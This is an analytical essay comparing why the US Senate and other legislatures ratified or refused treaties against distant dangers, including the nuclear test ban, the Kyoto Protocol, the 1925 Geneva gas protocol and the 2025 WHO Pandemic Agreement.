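The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress has occasionally resisted the government. In April 1999 it blocked a change to the highway law by a single vote, though it passed a revised version that autumn. But the Communist Party's leaders, who include the committee's chairman, decide which major bills and treaties it takes up. The same leadership signed the test ban treaty, so a long delay in the committee is almost certainly its own choice. In the US Senate, by contrast, Jesse Helms could hold the treaty in committee against the wishes of the president who had signed it.

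In June 1999 President Jiang Zemin wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* that his government would soon submit the treaty to the congress. The government had done so by May 2000, according to Bleek, but gave no date for a vote. Since then officials have usually said that China supports the treaty, that the legislature is still reviewing it, and that China has not tested since July 1996. In November 2009 Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama jointly promised to pursue ratification as soon as possible, but neither country has ratified the treaty.

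A review cannot be the real explanation for a delay of more than 26 years. Many outside analysts believe Beijing is waiting for Washington, and Jiang's article offers some support for this. He accused stronger countries of using disarmament to "reduce the armaments of others while keeping one's own intact". Cirincione thought at the time that China might hold the treaty back to show its displeasure with American policy.

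China may also want to keep the option of testing. A permanent test ban would leave it with far less test data than the United States, and it has been enlarging its arsenal quickly. Wanting to keep that option and waiting for the United States to ratify first would both delay Chinese ratification, and only American ratification would show which motive mattered more.

### India and Pakistan

India refused the test ban before it opened for signature. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaty by consensus, which allowed India to block the text there in August 1996. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons and let them keep improving those weapons in laboratories. It also objected to being one of the 44 countries that had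 to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, since it had already said it would not sign.

In India, the cabinet decides whether to join treaties, and parliament does not vote on them. That made it easy to change course, and India nearly did. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, then indicated that they would sign the test ban treaty by the autumn of 1999. But India's government lost a vote of confidence, and fighting broke out in Kashmir.

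When the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999, American diplomats lost their best argument for persuading India and Pakistan to sign, but the moment was already difficult. Pakistan's army overthrew the government on 12 October, the day before the Senate voted, and Atal Bihari Vajpayee began a new term as India's prime minister on the 13th. Neither country has signed since, though both have refrained from testing since 1998. Pakistan says it will not be the first in the region to resume testing, and in 2016 it offered India a two-country test ban.

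### Whether the American refusals caused the others

Howard, Kent and Putin all cited the United States to justify their decisions. This explanation is most believable for Howard, since Hill, who had negotiated Australia's terms, also attributed the refusal to loyalty to Bush. Canada ratified 21 months after Bush's decision, and the Duma approved the test ban six months after the Senate had refused it. Since both countries ratified knowing that the United States was outside, its absence cannot by itself explain why they later withdrew. By 2011 Canada was facing the bill for missing its target, and by 2023 Russia was at war in Ukraine and looking for ways to pressure the West. The American refusals made it easier for both governments to defend a choice they had other reasons to make.

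Britain and France ratified the test ban in April 1998 without waiting for the US Senate. Russia is the only other nuclear power to have ratified it. The European Union and Japan ratified Kyoto in 2002, after Bush had left it. In *The Persistence of the Kyoto Protocol*, Hovi, Skodvin and Andresen (2003) examined why industrial countries stayed with the treaty. They found little support for the idea that these countries expected the climate benefits to outweigh the costs or hoped to draw the outsiders in. They thought it more likely that the EU's climate institutions had built up momentum and that the EU wanted to be seen as a leader. If they are right, even the countries that accepted the treaty were not motivated mainly by the distant harm it was meant to prevent.

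The rules for entry into force also affected how much one holdout mattered. Kyoto could take effect without the United States, but the test ban cannot, so a government that ratifies the ban early gains no legal protection from the others. In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that the treaty could wait because India had refused to sign it and North Korea was unlikely ever to ratify. Russia has since used the American refusal in the same way. In September 2026 Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova blamed the treaty's poor prospects on several countries, "first of all" the United States, according to RIA Novosti (2026). Russia's own ratification is now one of the nine the treaty still needs.

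## Two treaties drafted after a catastrophe: poison gas in 1925 and pandemics in 2025

When the US Senate voted on Kyoto's terms in 1997 and on the test ban in 1999, few senators had felt the harm that either treaty was meant to prevent. Legislatures might behave differently once a threat has killed many people. Governments wrote the 1925 poison gas treaty after gas had caused about a million casualties in the First World War, and the 2025 pandemic treaty after Covid-19. The Senate shelved the gas treaty and took another 48 years to approve it. No legislature has yet been able to vote on the pandemic treaty.

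### A promise not to use gas first

The Geneva Protocol, which delegates signed on 17 June 1925, is barely a page long. Its members agree not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" against one another. The United States had first proposed a ban on exporting war gases, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*. France suggested banning their use instead, and Poland asked to include germ warfare.

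Countries could still make and store these weapons, and the protocol provided for no inspections or penalties. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the members made their promise only to each other. Any member could use gas against a country that had not joined or against rebels in a colony. A country attacked with gas could reply with gas, so in effect members promised only not to use it first against each other.

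The Senate had already accepted this promise in March 1922, when it voted 72 to 0 for a treaty from a naval conference in Washington that banned gas in almost the same words. That treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines. Bunn (1969), in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, attributes the easy approval partly to the secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes. Hughes had a former senator, Elihu Root, in the delegation and an advisory committee of prominent citizens to build support. His successor, Frank Kellogg, probably expected the Geneva Protocol to pass as smoothly, and he put no senator in the delegation and formed no advisory committee.

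### The campaign to keep gas

President Calvin Coolidge sent the protocol to the Senate in January 1926. The Foreign Relations Committee supported it in June, but the Senate did not debate it until December, almost 18 months after the signing. In 1922 the Senate had voted on an earlier treaty within seven weeks of its signing, which left opponents little time to organize.

The army's Chemical Warfare Service led the opposition. The army had created the service in 1918 to fight with gas, and after the war its officers had to persuade Congress to keep it. Bunn reports that the service won the help of two veterans' organizations, the American Legion and the Veterans of Foreign Wars, as well as chemical companies and the American Chemical Society. Hundreds of the society's members had worked for the service during the war. At a meeting in Los Angeles, more than a thousand chemists passed resolutions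 calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. Opponents also set up a lobby, the National Association for Chemical Defense, solely to stop ratification. Meselson, in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, notes that supporters had nothing comparable.

Of these groups, the veterans fit least well with the idea that suffering makes people want a treaty. Some had been through gas attacks, yet the Legion's legislative committee claimed that hundreds of thousands of soldiers had found gas to be "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to the online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure*. The Legion also asked Coolidge to withdraw his support for the protocol, according to *Poison Gas*, a newspaper report from the time.

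### The argument that gas was humane

James Wadsworth, a New York Republican who chaired the Military Affairs Committee, led the opponents in the Senate. He said gas was "the least cruel of any in the last war, as the figures prove". Casualty figures did seem to support him. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, Britain officially listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom at most 6,062, or 3.3%, died. An American article from 1935 gave a death rate of 2% for gas casualties and 24% for soldiers hit by bullets or shrapnel. David Reed, a Pennsylvania Republican who had served in the artillery, asked whether disabling a weak enemy with gas would not be more merciful than blowing up its peasants with shells.

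These figures covered soldiers, many of whom had masks and training by the end of the war. They included deaths but not men who survived with damaged lungs. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, warned in a letter supporting the protocol that scientists might discover a gas that killed instantly, and that armies could then poison whole populations. Meselson says the protocol's supporters in the Senate seemed unprepared to challenge the statistics.

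Pershing's argument depended on a weapon that did not exist yet, while Wadsworth could cite numbers from a war that everyone remembered. Experience of the harm helped the treaty's opponents in this case, because they could argue that the harm was bearable.

### The argument that others would cheat

Wadsworth also predicted that governments would disregard the protocol in wartime. In December 1925 the service's magazine, the Chemical Warfare Bulletin, printed the argument that every nation had to prepare for gas warfare whatever treaties it signed, because an enemy might break its promise.

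The protocol allowed countries to keep gas weapons, so the need for them was not a reason to reject it. Its supporters told the Senate that ratification would not impair American readiness to reply to a gas attack. Opponents argued more persuasively that Congress would be reluctant to pay for a weapon the country had promised not to use first. But Congress was reluctant even without ratification. The Chemical Warfare Service's budget averaged about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s and fell to $800,000 in 1934.

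The opponents did not think gas warfare was remote. The American Chemical Society told senators that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". In 1921 the British diplomat Lord Robert Cecil had used a similar prediction to press the League of Nations for action, warning that aircraft could soon drop poison bombs on cities. Both expected gas in the next war, but Cecil wanted governments to work together to make its use less likely, while the chemists wanted the United States to be ready to use it.

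### Shelved without a vote

The administration made little effort to answer the campaign. Coolidge did not mention the protocol in his annual message to Congress, which he delivered days before the debate. Few senators spoke, and the Senate held part of the debate in secret. William Borah, the Idaho Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, then withdrew the protocol from debate. Bunn presumes that Borah and the majority leader had concluded they lacked the votes. The protocol stayed with the committee until 1947, when President Harry Truman withdrew it along with other old treaties.

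Benjamin Cohen, an American diplomat, gave a different explanation in 1952, saying that the country had been retreating into isolationism and feared any treaty that came from Geneva, the home of the League of Nations. This probably contributed, since the gas ban the Senate approved in 1922 had come from a conference in Washington. But hostility to the League was not new, as the Senate had already rejected membership in 1920.

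Party does not explain the change either, because Republicans held the White House and the Senate in both years. The biggest change was in how much work each side had done. In 1922 Hughes had built support in advance, and Wadsworth was the only senator to speak against the treaty. By 1926 Kellogg had done little, while the army's Chemical Warfare Service had spent months organizing against the Geneva Protocol. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs in 1963 with promises about underground testing, but Coolidge apparently made no such bargain with the Chemical Warfare Service.

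The war was also four years further in the past by then, and some senators may have cared less about it. But the chemists and veterans had not forgotten it. The war that inspired the treaty had also created the Chemical Warfare Service and given it the allies who helped it stop the treaty.

### Approval in 1974

The United States largely kept to the protocol without joining it. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the country would use gas only if its enemies used it first. The armies fighting in Europe during the Second World War did not use gas against each other. Bunn, relying on a study by the army officer Frederick Brown, says that the main reason was fear of retaliation and that the treaty reinforced many officers' existing dislike of gas.

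Wadsworth was right that some governments would use gas despite the protocol. Italy, which had ratified it, used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

The protocol returned to the Senate because of the Vietnam War, in which American forces used tear gas and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. Other governments accused the United States of breaking the ban. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals and gave up biological warfare altogether. He sent the protocol back to the Senate in August 1970, but his administration said it did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

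This time the committee wanted a stricter ban than the president did. In April 1971 its chairman, J. William Fulbright, told Nixon that many members would rather postpone the treaty than approve it with that interpretation. The dispute lasted until December 1974, when President Gerald Ford's administration offered a compromise. Ford kept the narrow interpretation but promised, as a matter of policy, not to use herbicides first in war except around American bases. He also limited the first use of tear gas to defensive purposes such as rescuing downed aircrews. Fred Iklé, Ford's arms control director, admitted that no law would stop a later president from changing the policy, but said that doing so could have grave political consequences.

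The committee approved the protocol unanimously two days after Iklé's testimony. The Senate approved it on 16 December by 90 votes to none (Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1116*), and Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975. By then the United States had little left to give up, because Nixon had already renounced the first use of gas. Similarly, the country was already destroying its chemical weapons when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

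### What the Pandemic Agreement asks

Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and probably several times as many. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) members, adopted a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

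Members would have to watch for new diseases, protect health workers and help more regions make their own vaccines. The most disputed part is an exchange called pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the virus's genetic sequence through a network of laboratories. Companies could use these to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. In return, participating companies would sign contracts promising WHO a share of what they make during a pandemic, with a target of 20%. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

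This exchange of virus samples for vaccines comes from Covid. Many African countries waited months for vaccines while richer ones bought up the supply. In November 2021, when scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant, other governments responded with travel bans. Countries that had gone without vaccines now wanted a guarantee of them before they shared the next virus. Covid gave governments a reason to negotiate, but it also made some of them less willing to compromise.

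### The unfinished annex

The Assembly adopted the agreement without the detailed rules for this exchange, which negotiators were to finish as an annex by May 2026. They missed the deadline. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. It also allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026 if they finished sooner, though people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

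In July a group of African countries and the European Union each proposed a system. Both proposals included laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences and binding contracts with users. They differed on who would hold the samples and data, on what terms others could get them, and when a company would start to owe something in return. Governments also disagreed about whether to use standard contracts. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had submitted drafts of such contracts in December 2025. The alternative was for the annex to set only minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

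Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, questions the whole exchange. He directs Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines. He points out that withholding samples gives poor countries little leverage, because a company can often get a virus from another source. Tracking which company used which sequence may also be impractical, and restrictions could slow scientists developing a vaccine. Love would attach the obligation to the finished product instead. That would be easier to enforce, because a company needs a government's permission to sell a vaccine, but it would depend on the governments of countries where the vaccines are sold, some of which may not join.

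Negotiators met again in September and made some progress but did not reach consensus. They were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and several delegations saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against delay that month (Health Policy Watch (2026), *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who had helped lead the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest round ended on 13 November, and governments again promised to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO (2026), *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS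 Annex*).

As of early December 2026, no legislature has refused the agreement. It has no signatures or ratifications because it does not open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

### Sovereignty, cost and patents

The United States has already abandoned the agreement. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators, well over the 34 needed to block a treaty, wrote to President Joe Biden opposing it and insisting that any such agreement would need the Senate's consent. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and stop negotiating the agreement. He accused the organization of mishandling Covid and complained that China paid it far less than the United States did. The withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026.

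Critics in several countries have said that the agreement would let WHO override national governments. Slovakia's government objected on these grounds and forced the committee vote in 2025. The text expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans, which rebuts the strongest form of this complaint. It does not address the objection of people who distrust WHO so much, many of them because of Covid, that they want no new commitments to it.

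The cost is harder to judge because the agreement sets no fixed contribution. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would take about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding. The International Monetary Fund put the economic loss from Covid at $13.8 trillion through 2024. In 2021 Marco Marani and colleagues, who had studied four centuries of epidemics, estimated the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid at about 2% a year. If all three figures are roughly right, the expected loss is about $276 billion a year, and the extra spending would have to reduce that loss by about 4% to pay for itself. But the calculation covers the whole world, and the richest countries would provide most of the money.

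Drug companies and their home countries worried about having to share patents and manufacturing methods, while poorer countries wanted sharing to be a firm obligation. The final text leaves such transfers to voluntary, mutually agreed terms. That made the agreement easier for Europe to accept, but it made the share of vaccines promised in the annex more important to everyone else.

### How soon, against whom, and how likely

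| | Washington treaty | Geneva Protocol | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency ended | November 1918 | November 1918 | May 2023 |
| Reached a legislature for decision | March 1922 | December 1926 | May 2027 at the earliest |
| Time between them | 3 years 4 months | 8 years | At least 4 years |
| Organized opposition | Little | Army's gas service, veterans, chemists, chemical industry | US government, critics of WHO, drug companies on some terms |
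| Outcome | Approved 72–0 | Shelved, approved in 1974 | Pending |

The two gas treaties suggest that a government should move quickly after a disaster. But comparing them doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of organized opposition, because the delay in 1926 helped the opponents organize. Opposition to the pandemic treaty formed well before the treaty was finished, so a faster vote might have made less difference.

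Another disaster did not seem remote in either case. Many people in the 1920s expected gas in the next war. Marani's figure implies about an 18% chance of another pandemic like Covid within ten years, and a much higher chance within a lifetime. In 1926 the expectation of another gas war strengthened the case for keeping gas. Expecting another pandemic has a more mixed effect. A country cannot use a virus to deter other viruses, but it can stockpile vaccines for itself and leave the sharing to others.

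## Why legislatures refused: the explanations compared

Between 1922 and 2022 the US Senate dealt with nine comparable treaties against distant or uncertain dangers. It approved six and refused three: the Geneva Protocol in 1926, Kyoto's terms in 1997 and the full test ban in 1999. The table leaves out the pandemic treaty, which no legislature can vote on yet, and the foreign decisions, which governments largely made themselves. For the test bans, the industry column gives the position of the military chiefs or the weapons laboratories.

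| Treaty | Distance of the threat | Cost to the US, and who bears it | Main rivals bound? | Verification | Permanence | Industry's position | Executive effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington gas ban, 1922 | Gas war recent, another expected | Small; army's gas service | Yes, other naval powers | None | No end date | Little organized opposition | Strong, early | Approved 72–0 |
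| Geneva Protocol, 1926 | Gas war recent, another expected | Small; gas service, chemical firms | Only if they joined | None | No end date | Opposed | Weak | Shelved until 1974 |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Fallout present, spread of weapons remote | Modest; weapons laboratories | Yes, the Soviet Union | Easy | No end date, exit clause | Joint Chiefs agreed, for a price | Strong | Approved 80–19 |
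| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Mostly decades away | Definite; makers and users of CFCs | Yes, some with a delay | Fairly easy | No end date, limits could tighten | Supported | Strong, after an internal fight | Approved 83–0 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Decades away | Almost none | Loosely | National reports | Exit on a year's notice | Little opposition | Strong | Approved within a month |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Decades away | Disputed, perhaps large; coal, industry, farms | No, China and India exempt | Little disputed | Targets for 2008–2012, more expected | Opposed | Signed, never submitted | 95–0 against its terms |
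| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Uncertain, one recent attack | Small; chemical companies | Partly, some suspect states stayed out | Inspections, with gaps | No end date, exit clause | Supported | Strong, long bargaining | Approved 74–26 |
| Full test ban, 1999 | Spread of weapons remote, warhead failure also remote | Loss of testing certain, harm uncertain; weapons laboratories | Russia and China signed; India, Pakistan and North Korea did not | Hard for small tests | No end date, exit clause | Laboratory directors guarded | Late | Rejected 48–51 |
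| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | Already under way | Small, US law already required it; coolant makers | Yes, some with later deadlines | Fairly easy | No end date | Supported | Moderate | Approved 69–27 |

Permanence explains less than the 1999 debate suggested. Almost all of these treaties were open-ended, and senators objected to that mainly when a treaty would permanently take away something they thought the country might need.

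### The threat seemed remote

Kyoto best supports the explanation that legislatures refuse treaties because the threat is distant. Chuck Hagel told the Senate in 1997 that the need for the treaty was questionable and its harm certain, and nobody voted against his resolution. But the Montreal Protocol and the 1992 climate convention addressed dangers at least as distant, and the Senate approved both easily. The Senate also shelved the Geneva Protocol even though thousands of American veterans had been through gas attacks.

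Remoteness could still matter indirectly, if voters take little interest in harm that hasn't happened yet. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested how voters respond to prevention. They compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004, allowing for each county's usual leanings and each year's national mood. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

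Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no measurable votes, even though each dollar prevented an estimated $7 or so of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all. The government's spending matched this voting pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

A treaty against a distant threat is a kind of preparedness, so a senator who supports one can expect little thanks. But the study does not show that voters are simply short-sighted. Voters rewarded relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief from the final year. They also rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore undervalue prevention because nobody receives a check, and treaties never send anyone a check. (Too little preparedness money went to individuals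 for Healy and Malhotra to test whether voters would have rewarded that.)

Disasters change these priorities only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys counted answers differently, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

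Later research disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a national survey experiment and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Voters may still not reward prevention, because people can value it when a survey asks about it and then vote on other things. Most Americans told pollsters in 1999 that they supported the test ban, but few senators suffered politically for rejecting it.

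This evidence helps explain why refusing a treaty is politically safe, but not why senators refuse some treaties and approve others. Voters were probably no more attentive when the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol.

### The costs were certain and the benefits depended on others

Kyoto fits this explanation closely too. Senators expected higher energy prices at home, and China's growing emissions could have canceled out any American cuts. The Montreal Protocol also had a definite cost, but it restricted trade with outsiders, and American companies expected regulation even without a treaty.

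Elizabeth DeSombre offers a more general version of this argument. Before 1990 the United States often led in negotiating and ratifying environmental treaties because its own environmental laws were already stricter than those of most industrial countries. A treaty then required little new legislation and placed similar rules on foreign competitors. Bang, Hovi and Sprinz, who studied Kyoto through interviews, use her argument in *US presidents and the failure to ratify multilateral environmental agreements* (2012) to explain later failures to ratify. They count 11 major environmental treaties that presidents signed between 1989 and 2011 but the United States had not ratified. Seven stalled in the Senate, and presidents never submitted the other four. Many of the newer treaties needed controversial changes to American law.

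*The United States, the European Union, and international environmental law* (Kelemen and Knievel, 2015) describes the same period as something of a role reversal, with the United States falling behind the European Union in ratifying environmental treaties.

Because the list of 11 contains only failures, it can't by itself show that new domestic obligations sink treaties. We would also need to know how many of the environmental treaties that passed imposed such obligations. Bang and colleagues also report that in May 2012 the Senate had nine environmental treaties pending from 1990 or later and only one from before. Some of that gap exists because older treaties had more time to win approval.

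But DeSombre's argument fits the table. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons when it approved the 1997 ban, and Congress had already ordered the cuts that the Kigali Amendment requires. Even the Geneva Protocol passed in 1974, after Nixon had given up the first use of lethal gas.

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty restricting toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, shows how hard ratification can be when domestic law has to change. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both wanted to ratify it, but Congress could not agree on how the EPA should respond when the convention's members added chemicals to its list. Bang (2011), in *Signed but not ratified*, reports that one House bill would have made the agency conduct its own review and weigh costs against benefits before acting, while a rival bill would have accepted the international scientific review.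 The Montreal Protocol also let members tighten limits later, but when it was agreed, the EPA had already had the power to regulate ozone-depleting chemicals for a decade.

The Senate shelved the Geneva Protocol even though it let the United States keep its gas weapons and use them in reply to an attack, so a light burden helps a treaty but does not guarantee approval. The pattern is firmer for heavy burdens. In these nine cases, the Senate never accepted a large new burden that the country's main rivals escaped.

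### Nobody could check compliance

The two nuclear test bans are good evidence for this explanation. In 1963 the Senate approved a ban on tests in the air and under water, which other countries could easily detect. It later held up two limits on large underground tests until negotiators had strengthened the inspections, then approved both by 98 to 0. In 1999 it rejected a ban that included very small underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect.

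But the Senate has also approved arms agreements with hardly any way to check compliance. The 1922 gas treaty had none. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002, required each side to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. It had no inspection system and relied on that of an earlier treaty, which would expire before the deadline for the cuts. Senator John Kerry called SORT "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", but the Senate approved it 95 to 0.

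New START, Obama's replacement for the 2002 Moscow Treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and had a new inspection system. The Senate approved it in December 2010 by only 71 to 26. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two votes, particularly after Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, which may explain part of the difference. Still, New START had better inspections than the Moscow Treaty and drew far more votes against it. Senators may demand less proof of the other side's compliance when they trust the president who made the deal.

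### Party conflict met a two-thirds rule

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) explain that difference in trust. They list 15 major arms agreements between Washington and Moscow since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and Congress approved all nine, with no more than six senators opposing any of them. Democratic presidents signed six. The Senate approved four, rejected the test ban and never voted on SALT II, which Carter withdrew. If the two failures were distributed at random among the 15 agreements, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that Democratic presidents had signed both. The difference in approval rates is therefore weak evidence, but the difference in opposition votes is more striking.

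Their explanation starts from the fact that a president knows more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its word. Senators therefore try to infer the answer from the president's willingness to sign. In their model, *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on arms, *f* is its rival's share, and *g* is how much a politician values military strength compared with other spending. The politician's satisfaction is

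(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The second is the value of the country's military position relative to its rival's.

Suppose both countries spend a quarter of their resources on arms, and a treaty would cut each to a fifth. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

| | No treaty | Both sides comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
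| Hawkish president (*g* = 1) | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Dovish president (*g* = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

A hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can infer from a hawk's signature that the deal is probably safe. They can't infer this from a dove's signature, because a dove gains whether or not the rival complies.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a respected, hawkish senator who knows the subject. That senator usually wants concessions in return, most often more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. Other senators can trust the endorsement even when they know what the president gave for it, because a hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty.

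They argue that SALT II came close to passing this way. In 1979 Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, offered to support the treaty if Carter raised military spending by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, instead of the 3% he had proposed. On 12 December Carter announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, after which no affordable increase would have been enough. The political scientist Dan Caldwell concluded that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the second half of August 1979. His conclusion is more hopeful than the usual view that Carter never had the votes, but nobody can test it.

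To win Senate approval of New START, Obama promised $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal, then raised the total to $85 billion. Jon Kyl, who had organized the 1999 defeat of the test ban and was now bargaining for the Republicans, withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept its offer in place and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Kennedy's 1963 promise to continue underground nuclear tests seems to have been a similar concession. Clinton had almost no room to make one in 1999 because of the agreement on how to debate the test ban.

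The model may also explain why the argument over the 1999 vote never ended. Clinton blamed partisanship, while Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said the objections were about substance. In the model, a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no partisan motive, so the final vote alone can't distinguish them.

But party conflict alone does not fully explain the refusals. The same Senate leaders and nearly the same senators approved the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and rejected the test ban in 1999. Democrats voted with Republicans against Kyoto's terms.

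US presidents took longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party held more seats in Congress, according to Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), which followed 352 multilateral treaties signed by the United States from 1967 to 2011. An increase from 35% to 50% of the seats added nearly three years to the predicted median delay. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that presidents with many allies in Congress use the Senate's limited time for domestic laws, which win them more votes.

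The two-thirds rule also mattered less often than its reputation suggests. A simple majority would not have saved the test ban, and Kyoto's terms had no public defenders in the 1997 vote. The rule did stop the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty to protect species and share the profits from genetic resources. In 1994 the Democrats held the White House and 56 Senate seats, and the Foreign Relations Committee supported the treaty 16 to 3. Then 35 Republicans wrote that they would vote no, one more than they needed to block it.

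Bang traces the refusal to farmers and ranchers who feared new restrictions on their land, and concludes that home-state interests mattered more than which party controlled the government. But the administration told the senators that the treaty would not require new land-use rules, and Monsanto, Merck and several farm associations supported it. All 35 signers were Republicans, though Democrats represented farm states too, so party probably mattered more than Bang allows.

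### The president negotiated without the Senate

Two treaties banning poison gas support this explanation. In 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes put the Senate leaders of both parties, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, in the delegation that negotiated the first, and the Senate approved it unanimously. His successor sent no senator to Geneva to negotiate the second, and the Senate shelved it even though the ban was nearly identical. Before Kyoto, legislators had asked for assurances about developing countries as early as 1995, but the administration accepted a plan that ignored their request.

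Consultation does not always win support, however. Carter tried to win over Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator from Washington State, by letting Jackson's protégé Edward Rowny represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the SALT II delegation. Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Clinton won approval for the chemical weapons treaty mainly by bargaining after his predecessor had signed it. Late bargaining worked because the senators' demands could be met through conditions that did not require renegotiation with other governments. Conditions would have helped much less with Kyoto, because no promise from Clinton could limit China's emissions.

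A president may also sign without expecting approval. Bang and colleagues reason that presidents who simply misjudged the Senate would sign treaties that fell just short of the necessary votes. The biodiversity treaty fits that description, since it was at least two votes short and perhaps not many more. Kyoto doesn't, because the Senate had already rejected its terms 95 to 0. Bang and colleagues suggest that presidents in this position sign to please particular voters or to leave a legacy. A president who loses such an important vote still serves out a fixed term, whereas a prime minister might lose office. A president who isn't seeking 67 votes has little reason to ask what would win them, so in these cases the failure to consult the Senate is a result of not seeking its approval.

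### What nine cases can show

The table has seven possible causes and nine treaties. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. Nine treaties can cover at most nine of these, so many different explanations would fit the record perfectly.

The causes also tend to occur together. Industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the chemical weapons treaty and the Kigali Amendment, which each bound at least some of the main foreign competitors. It opposed Kyoto, which exempted China and India. Companies often support a treaty because it binds their competitors, so treating industry support and limits on competitors as separate causes would count the same fact twice. Executive effort is even harder to judge. A president may work less on a treaty because it looks likely to fail, in which case the weak campaign is partly a result of the opposition.

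People study Kyoto and the test ban largely because the United States refused them, which makes refusal look more common than it is. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352 treaties in their sample. They sorted the treaties by subject, such as human rights or arms control, but didn't measure how distant the danger was. Measuring that for the whole sample would be a much better test of whether distance matters, though it would still miss treaties that governments never negotiated because they expected the Senate to refuse.

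The Senate also holds up treaties that concern no distant threat. The United States signed the convention on discrimination against women but has not ratified it, although 189 countries are members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, opponents argued that UN monitoring would erode American self-government. Senators raise the same objection to treaties about future dangers, so a general dislike of international commitments could explain some refusals that look like indifference to the future.

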